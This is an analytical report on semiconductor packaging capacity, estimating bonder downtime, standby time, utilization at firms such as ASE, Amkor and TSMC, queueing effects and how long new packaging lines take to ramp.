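A thermocompression bonder heats and cools its bond head for every die. Besi's *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, the data sheet for a bonder suited to stacking memory, gives a top speed of 1,000 dies an hour with two heads. At that speed each head goes through 500 heating cycles an hour, or more than 75,000 in a week with 155 running hours. Repeated heating stresses the parts, and a small error in temperature or alignment can ruin a joint, so plants have to recalibrate the heads and replace worn parts. For recalibration, Besi offers a temperature sensor that technicians carry from one machine to the next.

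Bonders can also lose time to contamination. Many bonding processes use flux, a chemical that removes oxide from the solder, and Besi mentions it as a cause of downtime. Some processes instead put a paste under the die before bonding. The paste can contaminate the bond head, according to *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost* (2016), a presentation by the bonder maker Kulicke & Soffa.

Other stops are unplanned. Besi's bonder halts and raises an alarm when a monitored variable leaves its permitted range. Some halts need a repair, but in others, which engineers call assists, an operator only has to clear a problem such as a stuck die and restart the machine. *Efficiency Analysis of Die Attach Machines Using Overall Equipment Effectiveness Metrics* (Guste, Mariñas and Ong, 2024) lists loose screws in the part that holds the work, dirty pick-up tools and jammed rollers among the most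 common errors on one die-attach machine in the Philippines.

*Availability Improvement of Die Attach Machines* (Suraphan, 2022) reports that technicians at a Thai plant took 111 minutes on average to switch a machine to another product. They spent 30 of those minutes adjusting the wafer handling, 24 adjusting the pick-up of dies, and 15 fetching and checking materials, which they began only after the machine had stopped. Besi's bonder changes wafers automatically, but technicians change its pick-and-place tools by hand. An HBM maker that stacks the same memory die for months should need few full changeovers.

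Engineers also take machines out of production for trials. The Thai plant assigned 27 of its 185 die-attach machines, or 15%, to new products.

### From failure rates to uptime

Engineers describe a machine's reliability with a few averages. Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the number of running hours divided by the number of failures. Mean time between assists (MTBA) is running hours divided by the number of assists. Mean time to repair (MTTR) is the average time it takes to get a failed machine working again. For an output estimate, MTTR should be measured from when the machine stops, because an hour waiting for a technician reduces output as much as an hour of repair.

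For a machine that always has work, these averages give its uptime between planned stops:

uptime = 1 ÷ (1 + MTTR ÷ MTBF + time per assist ÷ MTBA)

Each fraction is the time lost per hour of running. Suppose a bonder fails once every 100 running hours and takes 3 hours to repair. It also needs a 2-minute assist every 2 hours. Planned maintenance and calibration take 6 hours a week.

- Failures cost 3 ÷ 100 = 0.03 hours per running hour.
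- Assists cost 2 minutes every 2 hours, or about 0.017 hours per running hour.
- Uptime between planned stops is 1 ÷ 1.047, or 95.5%.
- Planned work leaves 162 hours in the week, of which the bonder runs for 155. That is 92% of the calendar.

If the plant counted only failures as downtime, it could report an uptime of 97% for the same bonder.

Uptime also depends on how many people are on the shift. If one operator looks after many machines at night and takes 10 minutes to clear each assist, the bonder runs for about 145 hours a week (87% of the calendar) instead of 155. The machine is just as reliable, and the plant could recover the lost hours by hiring more operators.

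### What makers specify

Besi specifies an uptime above 95% for its bonder but doesn't define uptime or give the conditions. If planned maintenance counts as downtime, the bonder loses less than 8.4 hours a week to maintenance and faults combined. If it doesn't, six hours of planned maintenance a week would lower the specified minimum to 92% of the week.

A buyer would also want to know which stops the maker is responsible for. Makers have good reason to exclude stops caused by warped dies, untrained operators or a failed air supply, and to assume that the plant does all the recommended maintenance. The purchase contract should spell out these terms. *Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal*, Eitan's white paper on a new HBM process for the bonder maker ASMPT, ends with a notice that performance features are binding only if the contract includes them.

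Comparable uptime figures from other makers are hard to find:

- Hanmi promised "significantly improved productivity" for its newest HBM bonder, as Evertiq's *Hanmi Semiconductor launches TC Bonder 4 for HBM4* (2025) reported, and its distributor's product page, DKSH's *HANMI*, advertises "high productivity".
- ASMPT's *FIREBIRD TCB* reports more than 250 machines installed in mass production, which is some evidence that they are reliable enough to sell, and a handling cycle of under two seconds.
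- Hanwha introduced its thermocompression bonder only in 2025, according to its profile in SEMI's member directory, so it has had little time to build a record.
- For Kulicke & Soffa, Clauberg (2020), in *High-throughput, high-accuracy flip-chip bonding*, names uptime and conversion time among the costs a buyer should consider. The article sets a speed goal of 15,000 units an hour for a new flip-chip bonder, but no goal for uptime.

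Speed specifications can also overstate a bonder's output. A two-second handling cycle would allow 1,800 dies an hour on one head, but handling doesn't include heating and cooling. In the Kulicke & Soffa presentation, heating and cooling took up 71% of the cycle when the bonder worked through a film, as Samsung's and Micron's bonders do. The company's bonders had a "sprint" rate of 3,000 dies an hour with two heads, but its real bonding processes ran at about 900 to 1,100.

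Process settings can affect output more than uptime does. Film-coated dies become tacky when warm, so the bond head used to cool to 80°C before picking up each one. Kulicke & Soffa found a way to pick them up at 150°C, which raised output from 1,236 to 1,726 dies an hour, a 40% gain with no change in running hours. In the estimating formula, this gain belongs under rated throughput, not productive share.

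### What plants have measured

The two most detailed public studies both cover die-attach machines in Southeast Asia in 2022.

| | Suraphan | Guste and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Chip assembler in Thailand | Contract assembler in the Philippines |
| Period | January to October 2022 | August to December 2022 |
| Machines | 16 of one model, including one for new products | 20 of one model for repair time; the worst one for the figures below |
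| Availability | 81.9% | 79.4% |
| Performance efficiency | 95.7% | 64.6% |
| Quality efficiency | 99.8% | 84.9% |
| OEE | 78.2% | 43.6% |
| Main losses | Changeovers, 47% of lost time | Idling and short stops, 21.9%; breakdowns, 16.6%; slow running, 13.5% |

The Thai study is the better guide. Availability was steady, between 79.6% and 84.4% each month. Machines lost 18.1% of their time, and changeovers accounted for 47% of that loss, or 8.5% of total time. If the percentages refer to all 168 hours of the week, each machine spent about 14 hours a week on changeovers, enough for one two-hour changeover a day. That is plausible for a plant that makes many kinds of small package, as this one does, but an HBM line would lose much less time to changeovers.

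Without changeovers, the Thai machines would have been down roughly 10% of the time. They lost 9.6 hours to other causes for every 81.9 hours they were available, and 9.6 ÷ (81.9 + 9.6) is about 10%. Part of that lost time went to changing the type of glue, which an HBM bonder doesn't have to do. But many plants subtract planned maintenance from the total hours before they calculate availability, and if the Thai plant did so, the true downtime was higher.

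The recorded downtime may also leave out short stops. *Improving OEE data quality by automated data collection through identifying productivity potentials*, a project on wire bonders, describes how hard it is to record every stoppage and how losses recorded by hand can differ from losses under SEMI's definitions. A stop that nobody logs is counted as slow running. If such stops caused the whole 4.3% shortfall in the Thai machines' performance efficiency, their downtime excluding changeovers would be about 14%.

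Suraphan chose this model because it had the lowest utilization of the plant's ten die-attach models, 58.6% compared with 80.1% for the highest. The other models may therefore have had less downtime, although a lack of work also lowers utilization.

The Philippine plant ran three shifts a day, seven days a week. Going by the repair times that Guste and colleagues list, the 20 machines were out of order for an average of 152 hours each over five months, or 4% of the time (about 7 hours a week). The best machine lost 3.9% and the worst 5.2%. With planned maintenance and short stops added, these figures would fit a total downtime of 5% to 10%.

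But the study is weak support for any particular number, because its data have problems. The worst machine was out of order for 11,356 minutes, yet the paper lists 79,500 minutes of repairs for that machine's loose screws alone. The machine's breakdown loss of 16.6% also doesn't match its downtime of 5.2% of calendar time, unless the plant scheduled it to run less than a third of the time. Of the 100 monthly repair times, 98 lie between 1,550 and 2,000 minutes, whereas real breakdowns usually vary much more from month to month.

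Neither group of machines does the same job as an HBM bonder. Die-attach machines also pick dies from a cut wafer and place them, but they use glue. A thermocompression bonder has to control heat and force at every joint and often handles thinner dies, so it can fail in more ways. It may also get better care, since each hour of its time is worth more. TrendForce reported that Hanmi had around 60 support engineers at SK hynix before recalling them.

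### Stoppages along a line

Downtime at one step can stop the others. Suppose five machines stand in a row, each works 95% of the time, and product passes directly from one to the next. The line runs only when all five work, which is 77% of the time (0.95⁵) if their breakdowns are independent. If a machine can't break down while it waits for the others, the line runs 79% of the time.

A plant can recover much of the loss by holding stock between the steps. Suppose the bonders finish 40 stacks an hour and the tester breaks down for two hours. If there is room for 80 stacks in front of the tester, the bonders can keep running. If the tester then handles 44 stacks an hour when it restarts, it clears the backlog in 20 hours and the line has lost no output. The plant needs spare speed as well as storage space, because a tester that could only just keep up with the bonders would never clear the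 backlog.

Stock also has to build up before the bottleneck, so that it still has work when an earlier step fails. With enough stock before and after it, the bottleneck loses time only to its own stoppages, and the line in this example approaches 95%. A bonder that isn't the bottleneck can therefore stop for a while without affecting shipments.

Large plants also benefit from having many machines at each step. When one of 100 bonders fails, the step loses 1% of its capacity. The 77% figure would apply only if the plant linked single machines into separate chains. Besi's bonder can work in line with other machines or on its own, so an inspector would have to see the factory floor to know which arrangement a plant uses.

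Multiplying the uptimes of all five steps therefore gives too low an estimate for a plant with many parallel machines and plenty of stock. The result would be 77%, while the true figure is near 95%, or 1.23 times as high.

### Which losses an operator can cut

Changeovers are the easiest loss to reduce. At the Thai plant, Suraphan had technicians prepare materials while the machine was still running, and had an operator take sample dies to the microscope while the technician carried on with the set-up. Changeover time fell by 18%, to about 91 minutes, and availability rose from 81.9% to 84.6%. The faster changeovers would explain only about 1.5 percentage points of that rise. The rest may have come from changes of glue, which Suraphan also reorganised. Making one product for weeks at a time would save far more, up to the 8.5% of time that changeovers took.

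An operator can also postpone experiments. If the Thai plant had moved its 27 new-product machines to ordinary production, it would have had 17% more machines making chips. An HBM maker couldn't do this indefinitely, because it has to develop the next generation of memory, but a government that wanted as many accelerators as possible from an existing design might accept the delay.

Time saved by cutting maintenance tends to be lost later to breakdowns. *Test Handler Jam Reduction* (2025), from a technical symposium in the Philippines, reports that without proper maintenance, jams in the machines that move finished chips through testing get worse and become chronic. *Overall Equipment Efficiency (OEE) Enhancement in Manufacture of Electronic Components* (2018) compares three maintenance practices on two makes of die-attach machine and finds that planned maintenance raised OEE the most.

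There seem to be no public figures for how fast a neglected bonder deteriorates, but it wouldn't have to deteriorate much for skipping maintenance to reduce its running time. In the worked example, skipping all six hours of planned work would give the bonder 3.7% more running time if nothing else changed. But if it then failed more than about twice as often, with fewer than 44 running hours between failures instead of 100, it would run less than before.

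Scrap could remove the gain even sooner. If poor calibration lowered the success rate at each bond from 99% to 98.7%, the plant would lose enough good twelve-layer stacks to cancel the extra 3.7% of running time. A plant might be able to postpone maintenance for a few weeks without harm, but an estimate for a full year shouldn't count the skipped maintenance hours as extra output.

### A range for unavoidable downtime

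For a bonder that has staff and material, runs one product and isn't used for experiments, 5% is a reasonable lower limit for downtime. This matches Besi's specification of "above 95%" on the most favourable reading, which is that the figure already allows for planned maintenance. Slightly less downtime is possible under that specification, but nobody has published evidence that a plant achieves this over a year.

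The best central estimate is that bonders lose about 10% of their time to maintenance, faults and changeovers. The Thai machines lost close to that, excluding changeovers. The usual "world-class" benchmark of 90% availability, which Guste and colleagues cite, also implies a 10% loss. An upper limit of 15% allows for short stops that staff don't record and for the extra difficulty of thermocompression. A plant with inexperienced technicians or few spare parts could lose more.

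Over a year, 100 bonders are fit to work for 832,200 tool-hours at 5% downtime, 788,400 at 10%, and 744,600 at 15%. An inspector calculating maximum output should use 5%. Someone forecasting normal output could start from 10% and then subtract changeovers, engineering trials and idle time. If an estimator assumes 15% and the plant achieves 5%, this difference alone makes actual output only 1.12 times the estimate.

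## How much working time do commercial lines leave idle, and why?

A bonder that is staffed and in good repair still makes nothing when it has no work. At a plant with weak orders, this standby time can reduce output more than maintenance and faults combined. For example, Amkor's mainstream lines once ran at about 50% of capacity and have since recovered to over 70%, according to Statementdog's *艾克爾 (AMKR) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a summary and transcript of an earnings call. Lines that package AI chips have much less spare capacity.

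Packaging firms publish loading figures but not standby hours. The loading figures are still useful for comparing busy lines with slack ones and for working out what a firm means by "full".

### ASE's loading in 2025 and 2026

ASE's executives usually give one overall figure for packaging and testing each quarter. Statementdog transcribes two of the earnings calls, in *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2025) and *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), and MarketBeat transcribes the call for the first quarter of 2026. The figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 comes from a summary, TechInsights' *2026-02-12* (2026).

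| Quarter | Overall loading | Condition of particular lines |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | High 70s | Advanced packaging generally full; wire bonding improving |
| Q4 2025 | Around 80% | |
| Q1 2026 | Around 80% | New advanced lines installed but not yet earning; older lines being merged |
| Q2 2026 | 80% to 85% | Very close to full, except for lines entering service |

Wire bonding, the older method of connecting a die to its package with fine wires, accounted for much of the slack in 2025. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade publication, reported that ASE's flip-chip and bumping lines (bumping puts tiny solder balls on a wafer) were at full capacity, while packaging as a whole ran in the upper part of the 70% to 80% range. By July 2026, wire bonding capacity was also tight, and wafer sorting and final testing were close to full (Wang, 2026, *ASE sees full-year LEAP revenue topping US$3.5 billion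 amid tight packaging capacity*).

ASE called its figure for the first quarter of 2026 slightly misleading because of the new and merging lines. The new lines would generate most of their first revenue in the fourth quarter, so until then they lowered the average without adding capacity that customers could use.

Suppose 87% of a company's capacity is on established lines that run at 95%, and the other 13% is on new lines that make nothing yet. The overall loading is then 0.87 × 95%, or about 83%, which is in the middle of ASE's range for the second quarter of 2026. ASE doesn't publish its actual split between established and new lines.

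A remark by Tien Wu, ASE's chief operating officer, supports this reading. When an analyst asked what would drive growth in the third quarter, Wu answered that growing by 12% to 13% meant adding 12% to 13% more capacity. If the missing 15% to 20% had been machines that worked but had no orders, ASE could have met most or all of that growth by turning them on. Executives on an earnings call have a reason to make demand sound strong, but ASE also raised its planned investment for 2026 by $2 billion, to about $10.5 billion.

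三立新聞網's *快訊／日月光Q3財報出爐！營收達2441億 獲利翻1.5倍* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on ASE's results for the third quarter of 2026, gives revenue and profit but not loading. ASE forecast that packaging and testing revenue would rise by 11% to 13% in the third quarter and again in the fourth. Together, those rises would increase revenue by 23% to 28%. Lines running at 80% to 85% could increase output by at most 18% to 25% by reaching 100%, so ASE probably needed new machines, higher prices or both. Its established lines were probably about as full in the third quarter as in the second, whatever the overall loading was.

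A blended utilization figure should be applied to all the tools, including the new ones. If the hypothetical ASE split applied to 100 bonders, 87 would be established and 13 new. Multiplying all 100 by the blended 83% gives the work of 83 fully loaded bonders, and multiplying the 87 established ones by their own 95% also gives about 83. Multiplying only the 87 by the blended 83% gives 72, which is too low by a factor of 1.15 because it discounts for the new bonders twice.

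### Amkor and the plant in Nanjing

Utilization can be uneven within a single company. Amkor's advanced lines were already fuller than its mainstream ones early in 2026. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Amkor gross margin climbs to 18.3% as computing mix offsets consumer weakness* that third-quarter demand was strong from computing and car makers but weak for phones and consumer electronics. Amkor could be turning away work for one kind of package while machines for another sat idle.

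Location also leaves lines idle, because a customer who wants chips packaged in one country can't always use an idle machine in another. Statementdog lists two examples for Amkor: a transfer of one product family from Korea to Vietnam, which will disrupt work into the first half of 2027, and a new plant in Arizona, which the company expects to run well below capacity in 2027 and 2028. ASE's plants outside Taiwan also had low utilization in mid-2025, according to Statementdog's *日月光投資控股 (ASX) 2025 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2025).

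Utilization at the Nanjing plant in China doubled between 2022 and the first half of 2025. The plant does almost no AI packaging, so this is weak evidence of how heavily Chinese AI lines are used. But it shows how much orders alone can raise a plant's output, because output would also have doubled if capacity had stayed the same.

### The report of 60% at TSMC

In August 2025, Chen and Chen reported a much lower figure in the DIGITIMES article *CoWoS capacity utilization reportedly only 60% amid AI boom*. They cited reports that TSMC was using only 60% of its CoWoS advanced packaging capacity, but didn't name the original source or say how it had measured capacity.

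Their contacts in the supply chain said that TSMC might have expanded faster than demand grew, or that Nvidia and other customers might have temporarily changed how many wafers they were starting. The article also described signs that TSMC was holding back on buying packaging equipment. It suggested that if the 60% figure was right, new equipment orders would probably slow until TSMC began fitting out its next plants.

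Alternatively, the figure may have compared output with all installed tools, including ones not yet in production. Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough check. If capacity grew steadily between the midpoints of its ranges, it rose from 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 59,000 at the end of August 2025. If each new tool took six months to begin useful production, output in August would have matched the capacity of late February, about 43,000 wafers a month, and utilization would have been 72%.

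For utilization to reach 60%, output would have had to fall to about 35,500 wafers a month, which is less than TSMC's lines could handle at the start of the year. New tools could therefore explain much of the reported slack, but probably not all of it, because some established tools would have been idle too.

Other evidence from 2025 makes the 60% figure hard to believe for more than a short period. Epoch AI estimates that four US chip designers alone were still buying more than 80% of CoWoS supply. ASE said its own advanced lines were generally full in the third quarter, the same quarter as the 60% report. DIGITIMES itself later reported that supply of this kind of packaging remained tight and that several customers were considering an alternative that ASE had developed. None of this evidence directly measures how much TSMC's machines were used, and customers can pay for capacity and then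 use less of it for a few weeks.

By mid-2026 the shortage was clear. On ASE's July call, Wu described the situation as "really capacity constrained" and said he was repeating TSMC's response. In October, 三立新聞網's *CoWoS+TPU爆發！「這封測大廠」吃下台積電外溢訂單 目標價上看800元* (2026) reported that analysts thought CoWoS work was spilling over from TSMC to ASE. This report is weaker evidence because the analysts were recommending ASE's shares. Another broker, in 三立新聞網's *封測產能吃緊全面暴漲！「這大廠」Q4毛利率有望衝23% 目標價上看843元* (2026), thought the shortage of packaging capacity was spreading to older and analog chips.

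The 60% figure may reflect a brief dip in customers' orders, a count that included unfinished lines, or a mistake. Whichever it was, an estimator shouldn't use it for TSMC in late 2026. If the lines run at 90% of stated capacity, an estimate of output based on 60% would be a third too low.

### What "full" meant in 2021

During the 2021 chip shortage, when customers would take everything a plant could make, SMIC, China's largest foundry, reported utilization of 100.4% for the second quarter, and Hua Hong reported 110.9% for the third. Both figures are percentages of stated capacity, not of calendar time.

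Hua Hong's peak utilization in 2021 was less than two percentage points above its 109.5% in the third quarter of 2025, when there was no comparable worldwide shortage and the company had expanded greatly. This suggests that Hua Hong's plants can't sustain much more than 110% of stated capacity for a quarter.

ASE, in contrast, considered itself very close to full at 80% to 85%. Hua Hong's machines weren't necessarily working longer hours than ASE's, because ASE's figure includes new lines that aren't producing and averages across packaging and testing, which use very different machines. ASE was struggling to install machines fast enough, but an analyst who took 110% as the limit for every company would conclude that it had at least 25 percentage points to spare.

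How output responds when orders rise is therefore a safer guide to a line's slack. If output rises within weeks, the line had working machines on standby. If the company says it must first buy equipment, as ASE did, the machines at the steps that limit output probably had little standby time left.

### Why a busy line keeps some spare time

Even a plant with plenty of orders has reason to leave some hours idle, because work arrives irregularly. Time left idle in the morning can't be recovered when two batches arrive together in the afternoon. The busier a machine is on average, the less spare time it has to clear a backlog.

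The mathematician John Kingman published a formula for this in 1961. For one machine with a queue in front of it:

average wait ≈ [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × [(Ca² + Cs²) ÷ 2] × τ

- ρ (rho) is the fraction of its available time that the machine is busy, which is FabTime's definition of utilization.
- Ca measures how irregularly work arrives. It is the standard deviation of the time between arrivals divided by the average time between them. It is 0 if work arrives like clockwork and 1 if it arrives at random.
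- Cs is the same measure for the time the machine takes to process each batch.
- τ (tau) is the average processing time.

The first term rises slowly and then very fast. It is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 at 80% busy and 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 at 95%. Suppose a batch of dies takes one hour to bond and both kinds of irregularity are 1, so the middle term is also 1. The average batch then waits 4 hours at a bonder that is busy 80% of the time and 19 hours at one that is busy 95%, although the second bonder makes only 19% more product.

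Long waits cost a commercial firm money. At 80% utilization, about 3 batches are waiting on average, and at 95% about 18 are. Someone has to pay for those dies before anyone can sell them. If there is also a queue in front of the testers downstream, they will take longer to discover that the bonder is making bad joints, and the plant will spoil more product in the meantime.

Customers dislike unpredictable waits even more than long ones. ASE told investors that customers "prefer manufacturing certainty" and want to know exactly when wafers, packaging and testing will be available. A packaging firm that schedules work for every available hour has no spare time to catch up when something goes wrong, so it will sometimes miss a delivery date that its customer has planned a product launch around.

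However, Kingman's formula describes a single machine, and a large plant has many. When several bonders can all do the same work, they can share one queue, and a batch goes to whichever bonder is free first. An approximation that the mathematician Hirotaka Sakasegawa published in 1977 extends the formula to this case. It multiplies the irregularity term and the processing time by

ρ^(√(2(m + 1)) − 1) ÷ [m × (1 − ρ)]

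where m is the number of machines. With one machine, this reduces to Kingman's first term. The table gives the average wait for the same one-hour batches.

| Busy | One bonder | 10 sharing a queue | 100 sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 hours | 13 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| 90% | 9 hours | 41 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 95% | 19 hours | 1.7 hours | 6 minutes |
| 99% | 99 hours | 9.6 hours | 53 minutes |

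Queueing alone is a good reason for a plant with a single special-purpose machine to leave it idle a fifth of the time, but it is almost no reason for a plant with 100 interchangeable bonders to do so. If a big memory line has a lot of standby, the cause is more likely to be a lack of orders or material, or rules that restrict which bonder may do which job.

Real lines fall somewhere between the columns. A customer may approve only certain machines for its product, which splits a group of 100 into smaller groups. Batches may also arrive in clumps after an upstream machine is repaired, which makes waits longer than those in the table.

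Repairs also affect the formula by raising Cs, because a batch that is on the bonder when the machine fails has to wait for the repair. For the same total downtime, one six-hour repair lengthens queues more than six one-hour repairs. A plant that fixes its machines quickly can therefore keep them busier without longer waits.

### Uneven orders, product mix and missing inputs

Seasonal demand is the most predictable cause of uneven orders. Many electronic products sell best at the end of the year, and ASE's work normally slows down afterwards. In the first quarter of 2026, its electronics assembly revenue fell 10%, while packaging and testing had no such dip. ASE said that AI products don't seem to follow the seasonal pattern of consumer devices.

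Swings in orders affect how much capacity a firm needs. Suppose a plant needs all its bonders in the busier half of the year, and orders fall by 30% in the other half. Its average loading is 85%, even though it has no more machines than its customers require. With constant AI orders, the same plant could run near 100% of its stated capacity all year.

Orders also shift between products. A firm can use spare phone-packaging machines for AI accelerators only if the machines are suitable and the customer has approved them. For example, Chen and Chen recall that early in the AI boom, TSMC converted an InFO line at Longtan to help make CoWoS packages. InFO is another of TSMC's advanced packages, and the two processes could share some of the equipment. Standby time on a line for one product can therefore become AI output, but only after engineers move and adapt the tools.

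Making many products lowers utilization even when total orders are steady. Recipes and processing times differ between products, which raises Cs, and each product needs its own parts and materials, which may arrive at different times. Planners may also hold a machine idle for an urgent order due in two hours because starting another product would mean a long changeover. This waiting counts as standby, while changeovers count as downtime.

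The last common cause is missing inputs. A bonder can't work without dies, and the plant may not control their supply. Amkor's packaging work for Android phones suffered in 2026 partly because memory was scarce. The shortage may have reduced Amkor's orders rather than its own supply of parts, because a phone maker that can't get enough memory may order fewer of the phone's other chips too.

A shortage of memory can stop an accelerator packaging line. If a plant has HBM for only 70% of the packages it could make, its machines will be on standby about 30% of the time they could have been working. Machines in an HBM plant will likewise be on standby if DRAM wafers are scarce. This may well be happening in China, where an HBM shortage limits Huawei.

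Standby from missing inputs differs from the other kinds because an operator can't recover it by working harder or accepting delays. The operator needs more memory from new production, imports or a stockpile. A stockpile can make the effect temporary, because a plant that saved dies for three months could later run its bonders much harder than its monthly supply of new dies would allow.

### How much of the idle time could an operator use?

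A government that wanted as many accelerators as possible could remove several of the reasons for standby. It could make one design for a year, supply work at a constant rate, and let individual batches finish a few days late.

Steadier work shortens the queue at every level of utilization. If making a single product halves both Ca and Cs, from 1 to 0.5, the middle term of Kingman's formula falls from 1 to 0.25. A single bonder could then be busy 94% of the time with the same four-hour average wait as at 80%, and produce 18% more.

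Tolerating delay as well would increase the gain only slightly, because little standby time would be left to remove. The gain depends mostly on how busy the line was to begin with. The following table assumes 100 bonders that are able to run for 90% of calendar time, and an operator who raises the share of that time they spend working to 95%.

| Busy fraction before | Productive share before | Productive tool-hours a year before | At 95% busy | Ratio |
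|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 473,000 | 749,000 | 1.58 |
| 80% | 72% | 631,000 | 749,000 | 1.19 |
| 90% | 81% | 710,000 | 749,000 | 1.06 |

An inspector who based an estimate on a half-empty commercial line could therefore be badly wrong about what the same machines can do. If the line was already busy, standby time might throw the estimate off by only a few percent.

Operators can accept only so much delay. Some packaging materials have a short working life, and cleaned metal surfaces begin to oxidise again, so a plant can't leave every half-finished stack in a queue for days. Long queues also need storage space and a larger stock of dies. Busier bonders would produce the full gain in the table only if bonding was the slowest step or the other steps also had spare capacity. ASE's testers were nearly full in July 2026, and in a plant like that, busier bonders might only add to the packages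 waiting to be tested.

A reasonable central assumption is that an established line with strong AI orders and enough material works 90% of its available time, with a range of 80% to 95%. No packaging firm publishes its standby hours, so this is a judgment based on ASE's description of its lines and on how short the queues can be in a large plant. For a mainstream line in a weak market, 50% to 70% would be more realistic. A forecast of Chinese output should start with how much memory the bonders will have, because if dies are scarce, that supply will determine how long the bonders work.

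An inspector calculating a ceiling on output should allow very little standby, perhaps 5% of available time for a small plant with a few specialised machines and 1% for a large plant with interchangeable bonders. In the example above, the average wait at such a large plant would be less than an hour even with the bonders busy 99% of the time. If the inspector can verify that the plant has too few dies to keep its bonders busy, they can set a lower ceiling based on the die supply, which must include any dies the operator has in storage.

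## How long does a new packaging line take to reach full output?

A new bonder adds to output only after technicians have installed it and shown that it makes acceptable product, and it may then run below full output for months. The time from order to first production depends mainly on what the plant already has. Bonders added to a working HBM line can probably start production four to six months after the order. A complete new line for AI packages takes about a year if a suitable building exists, and a new site usually takes two years or more. A new line then needs perhaps another six to twelve months to reach full output.

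These figures rest largely on contract deadlines and company plans, because firms seldom announce when a line has reached full output.

### The stages of a start-up

| Stage | What happens | Reasonable duration |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The plant chooses a machine and signs a contract | Weeks for a model it already uses, far longer for an untried one |
| Delivery | The supplier builds, tests and ships the machine | 2.5 to 4 months for a bonder |
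| Installation | Technicians place the machine, connect it and calibrate it | 2 to 4 weeks for one bonder, several months for a complete line |
| Qualification | Trial runs show that the machine or line makes acceptable product | About a month for another copy of a bonder in use, 3 to 9 months for a new kind of line |
| Ramp | Output climbs from the first product to the full plan | 1 to 3 months for added bonders, 6 to 12 for a new line |

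The figures for installing and qualifying a single bonder, and for ramping up added bonders, are judgments because no public source seems to give them.

Adding up the stages can overestimate the total time, because a firm in a hurry overlaps them. Jun He, TSMC's vice president for advanced packaging, said in September 2025 that AI customers had cut the time between finishing a design and mass-producing it from seven quarters to three, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Speeds Advanced Packaging Ramp to Three Quarters, Stresses Local Equipment* (2025). As a result, he said, TSMC has to build capacity and order machines while it is still developing the process, and adjust the machines afterwards.

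### How soon suppliers deliver bonders

South Korean equipment makers announce many of their contracts, often with an end date. The clearest examples are three sales to SK hynix, reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Semitek signs TC Bonder contract for SK Hynix HBM manufacturing* and *SK Hynix Places 9.7 Billion Won TC Bonder Order with Hanmi Semiconductor*, and in Hong's *Hanmi Semiconductor wins 44.2 billion won HBM4 bonder order* (2026).

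| Supplier | Announced | Value | End date | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanwha Semitech | 27 March 2025 | 21 billion won | July 2025 | 3 to 4 months |
| Hanmi | 14 January 2026 | 9.65 billion won, about 3 bonders | 1 April 2026 | 11 weeks |
| Hanmi | 8 June 2026 | 44.2 billion won, about 15 bonders | 2 September 2026 | 12 weeks |

The June order was about five times as large as the January one, but Hanmi had only nine more days to fill it. For orders of this size, the number of machines doesn't seem to affect delivery time much.

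The true wait may be longer than these contracts suggest. SK hynix could have told Hanmi what it needed before signing, which would have let Hanmi start building early. Hanmi also had little other work at the time. Its sales in the first quarter of 2026 were 65.5% lower than a year earlier, according to Hong, as customers held back orders during the change to HBM4, the newest generation of memory.

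A busier equipment supplier would probably take longer to deliver. 박 (2026) reported in July, in *한미반도체, '창사 최대' 8공장 추진…AI 반도체 슈퍼사이클 선제 대응*, that Hanmi thinks equipment could run short from 2027 and plans its largest factory yet. By October, revenue from some of Hanmi's machines had slipped from the third quarter to the fourth, according to 박 (2026) in *한미반도체, 3분기 영업익 34% 증가…SK하이닉스 감사패도*. Late deliveries could be the cause, but so could customers taking longer to accept the machines.

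Some contract end dates reflect the buyer's building schedule more than the supplier's speed. In October 2026, Hanmi sold 24.5 billion won of machines for cutting and sorting packages to Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which makes the substrates that chips sit on. *한미반도체, 삼성전기서 245억 장비 수주…첫 대형 발주* (권, 2026) gives an end date of 17 December 2027, more than 14 months later. But the buyer is still expanding the plant and won't start production on the new line until September 2028, so it doesn't need early delivery.

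The disclosures also miss some sales. Hanmi has started supplying a Taiwanese foundry with bonders for AI processors, according to ETNews's *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급…양산 라인 확보* (2026). Hanmi hasn't published the customer's name or the size of the order, but the newspaper estimates that the order was just under the threshold for mandatory disclosure.

A plant that has all its bonders may still be waiting for other equipment. TrendForce's *TSMC Advanced Packaging CapEx Projected to Grow 24% CAGR in 2025–27* (January 2026) cited industry sources who saw equipment as the main obstacle to expanding advanced packaging, especially the vacuum systems that coat wafers with thin films of metal.

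### Why ASE's AI lines start slowly

ASE calls its most advanced packaging and testing LEAP (leading-edge advanced packaging), and much of it is for AI. For some LEAP products, ASE only mounts a nearly finished assembly on its substrate. It is now adding "full process" lines, which carry out all the main steps of making a package like CoWoS.

Kenneth Hsiang, ASE's head of investor relations, said on the April 2026 call (transcribed by MarketBeat) that LEAP lines take longer to start because they need many different machines, which ASE has to install together and at scale, then tune as a set. He contrasted this with wire bonders and testers, which a packaging firm can buy a few at a time.

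A plant that adds ten wire bonders to a working line can start using each one as soon as it passes its own trials, even if another fails. A new full-process line with ten kinds of machine can't ship anything until all ten are ready. If each kind has a 90% chance of being ready by a given date, and the delays are independent, the whole line has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of being ready by then.

Engineers also have to tune the machines together, because heat at one step can warp a package enough to cause bad joints at the next. They may discover this problem only by running product through the whole line.

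ASE was partway through tuning and qualifying its full-process lines in April and expected most of their 2026 revenue in the fourth quarter. That suggests at least two quarters between tuning and substantial output. Meanwhile, depreciation on the new machines rose faster than revenue.

In July, ASE was still on track for about $300 million of full-process revenue in 2026, according to Statementdog. That would be about 8% of the $3.7 billion in total LEAP revenue it then expected. After the third quarter, SETN's *LEAP放量吞CPU大單 ！「這封測大廠」毛利率衝破30% 目標價喊上1050元* (2026) reported that new LEAP capacity had exceeded expectations. This is weak evidence about the full-process lines, because LEAP also includes testing and simpler packaging, and the report drew on a broker who was recommending ASE's shares.

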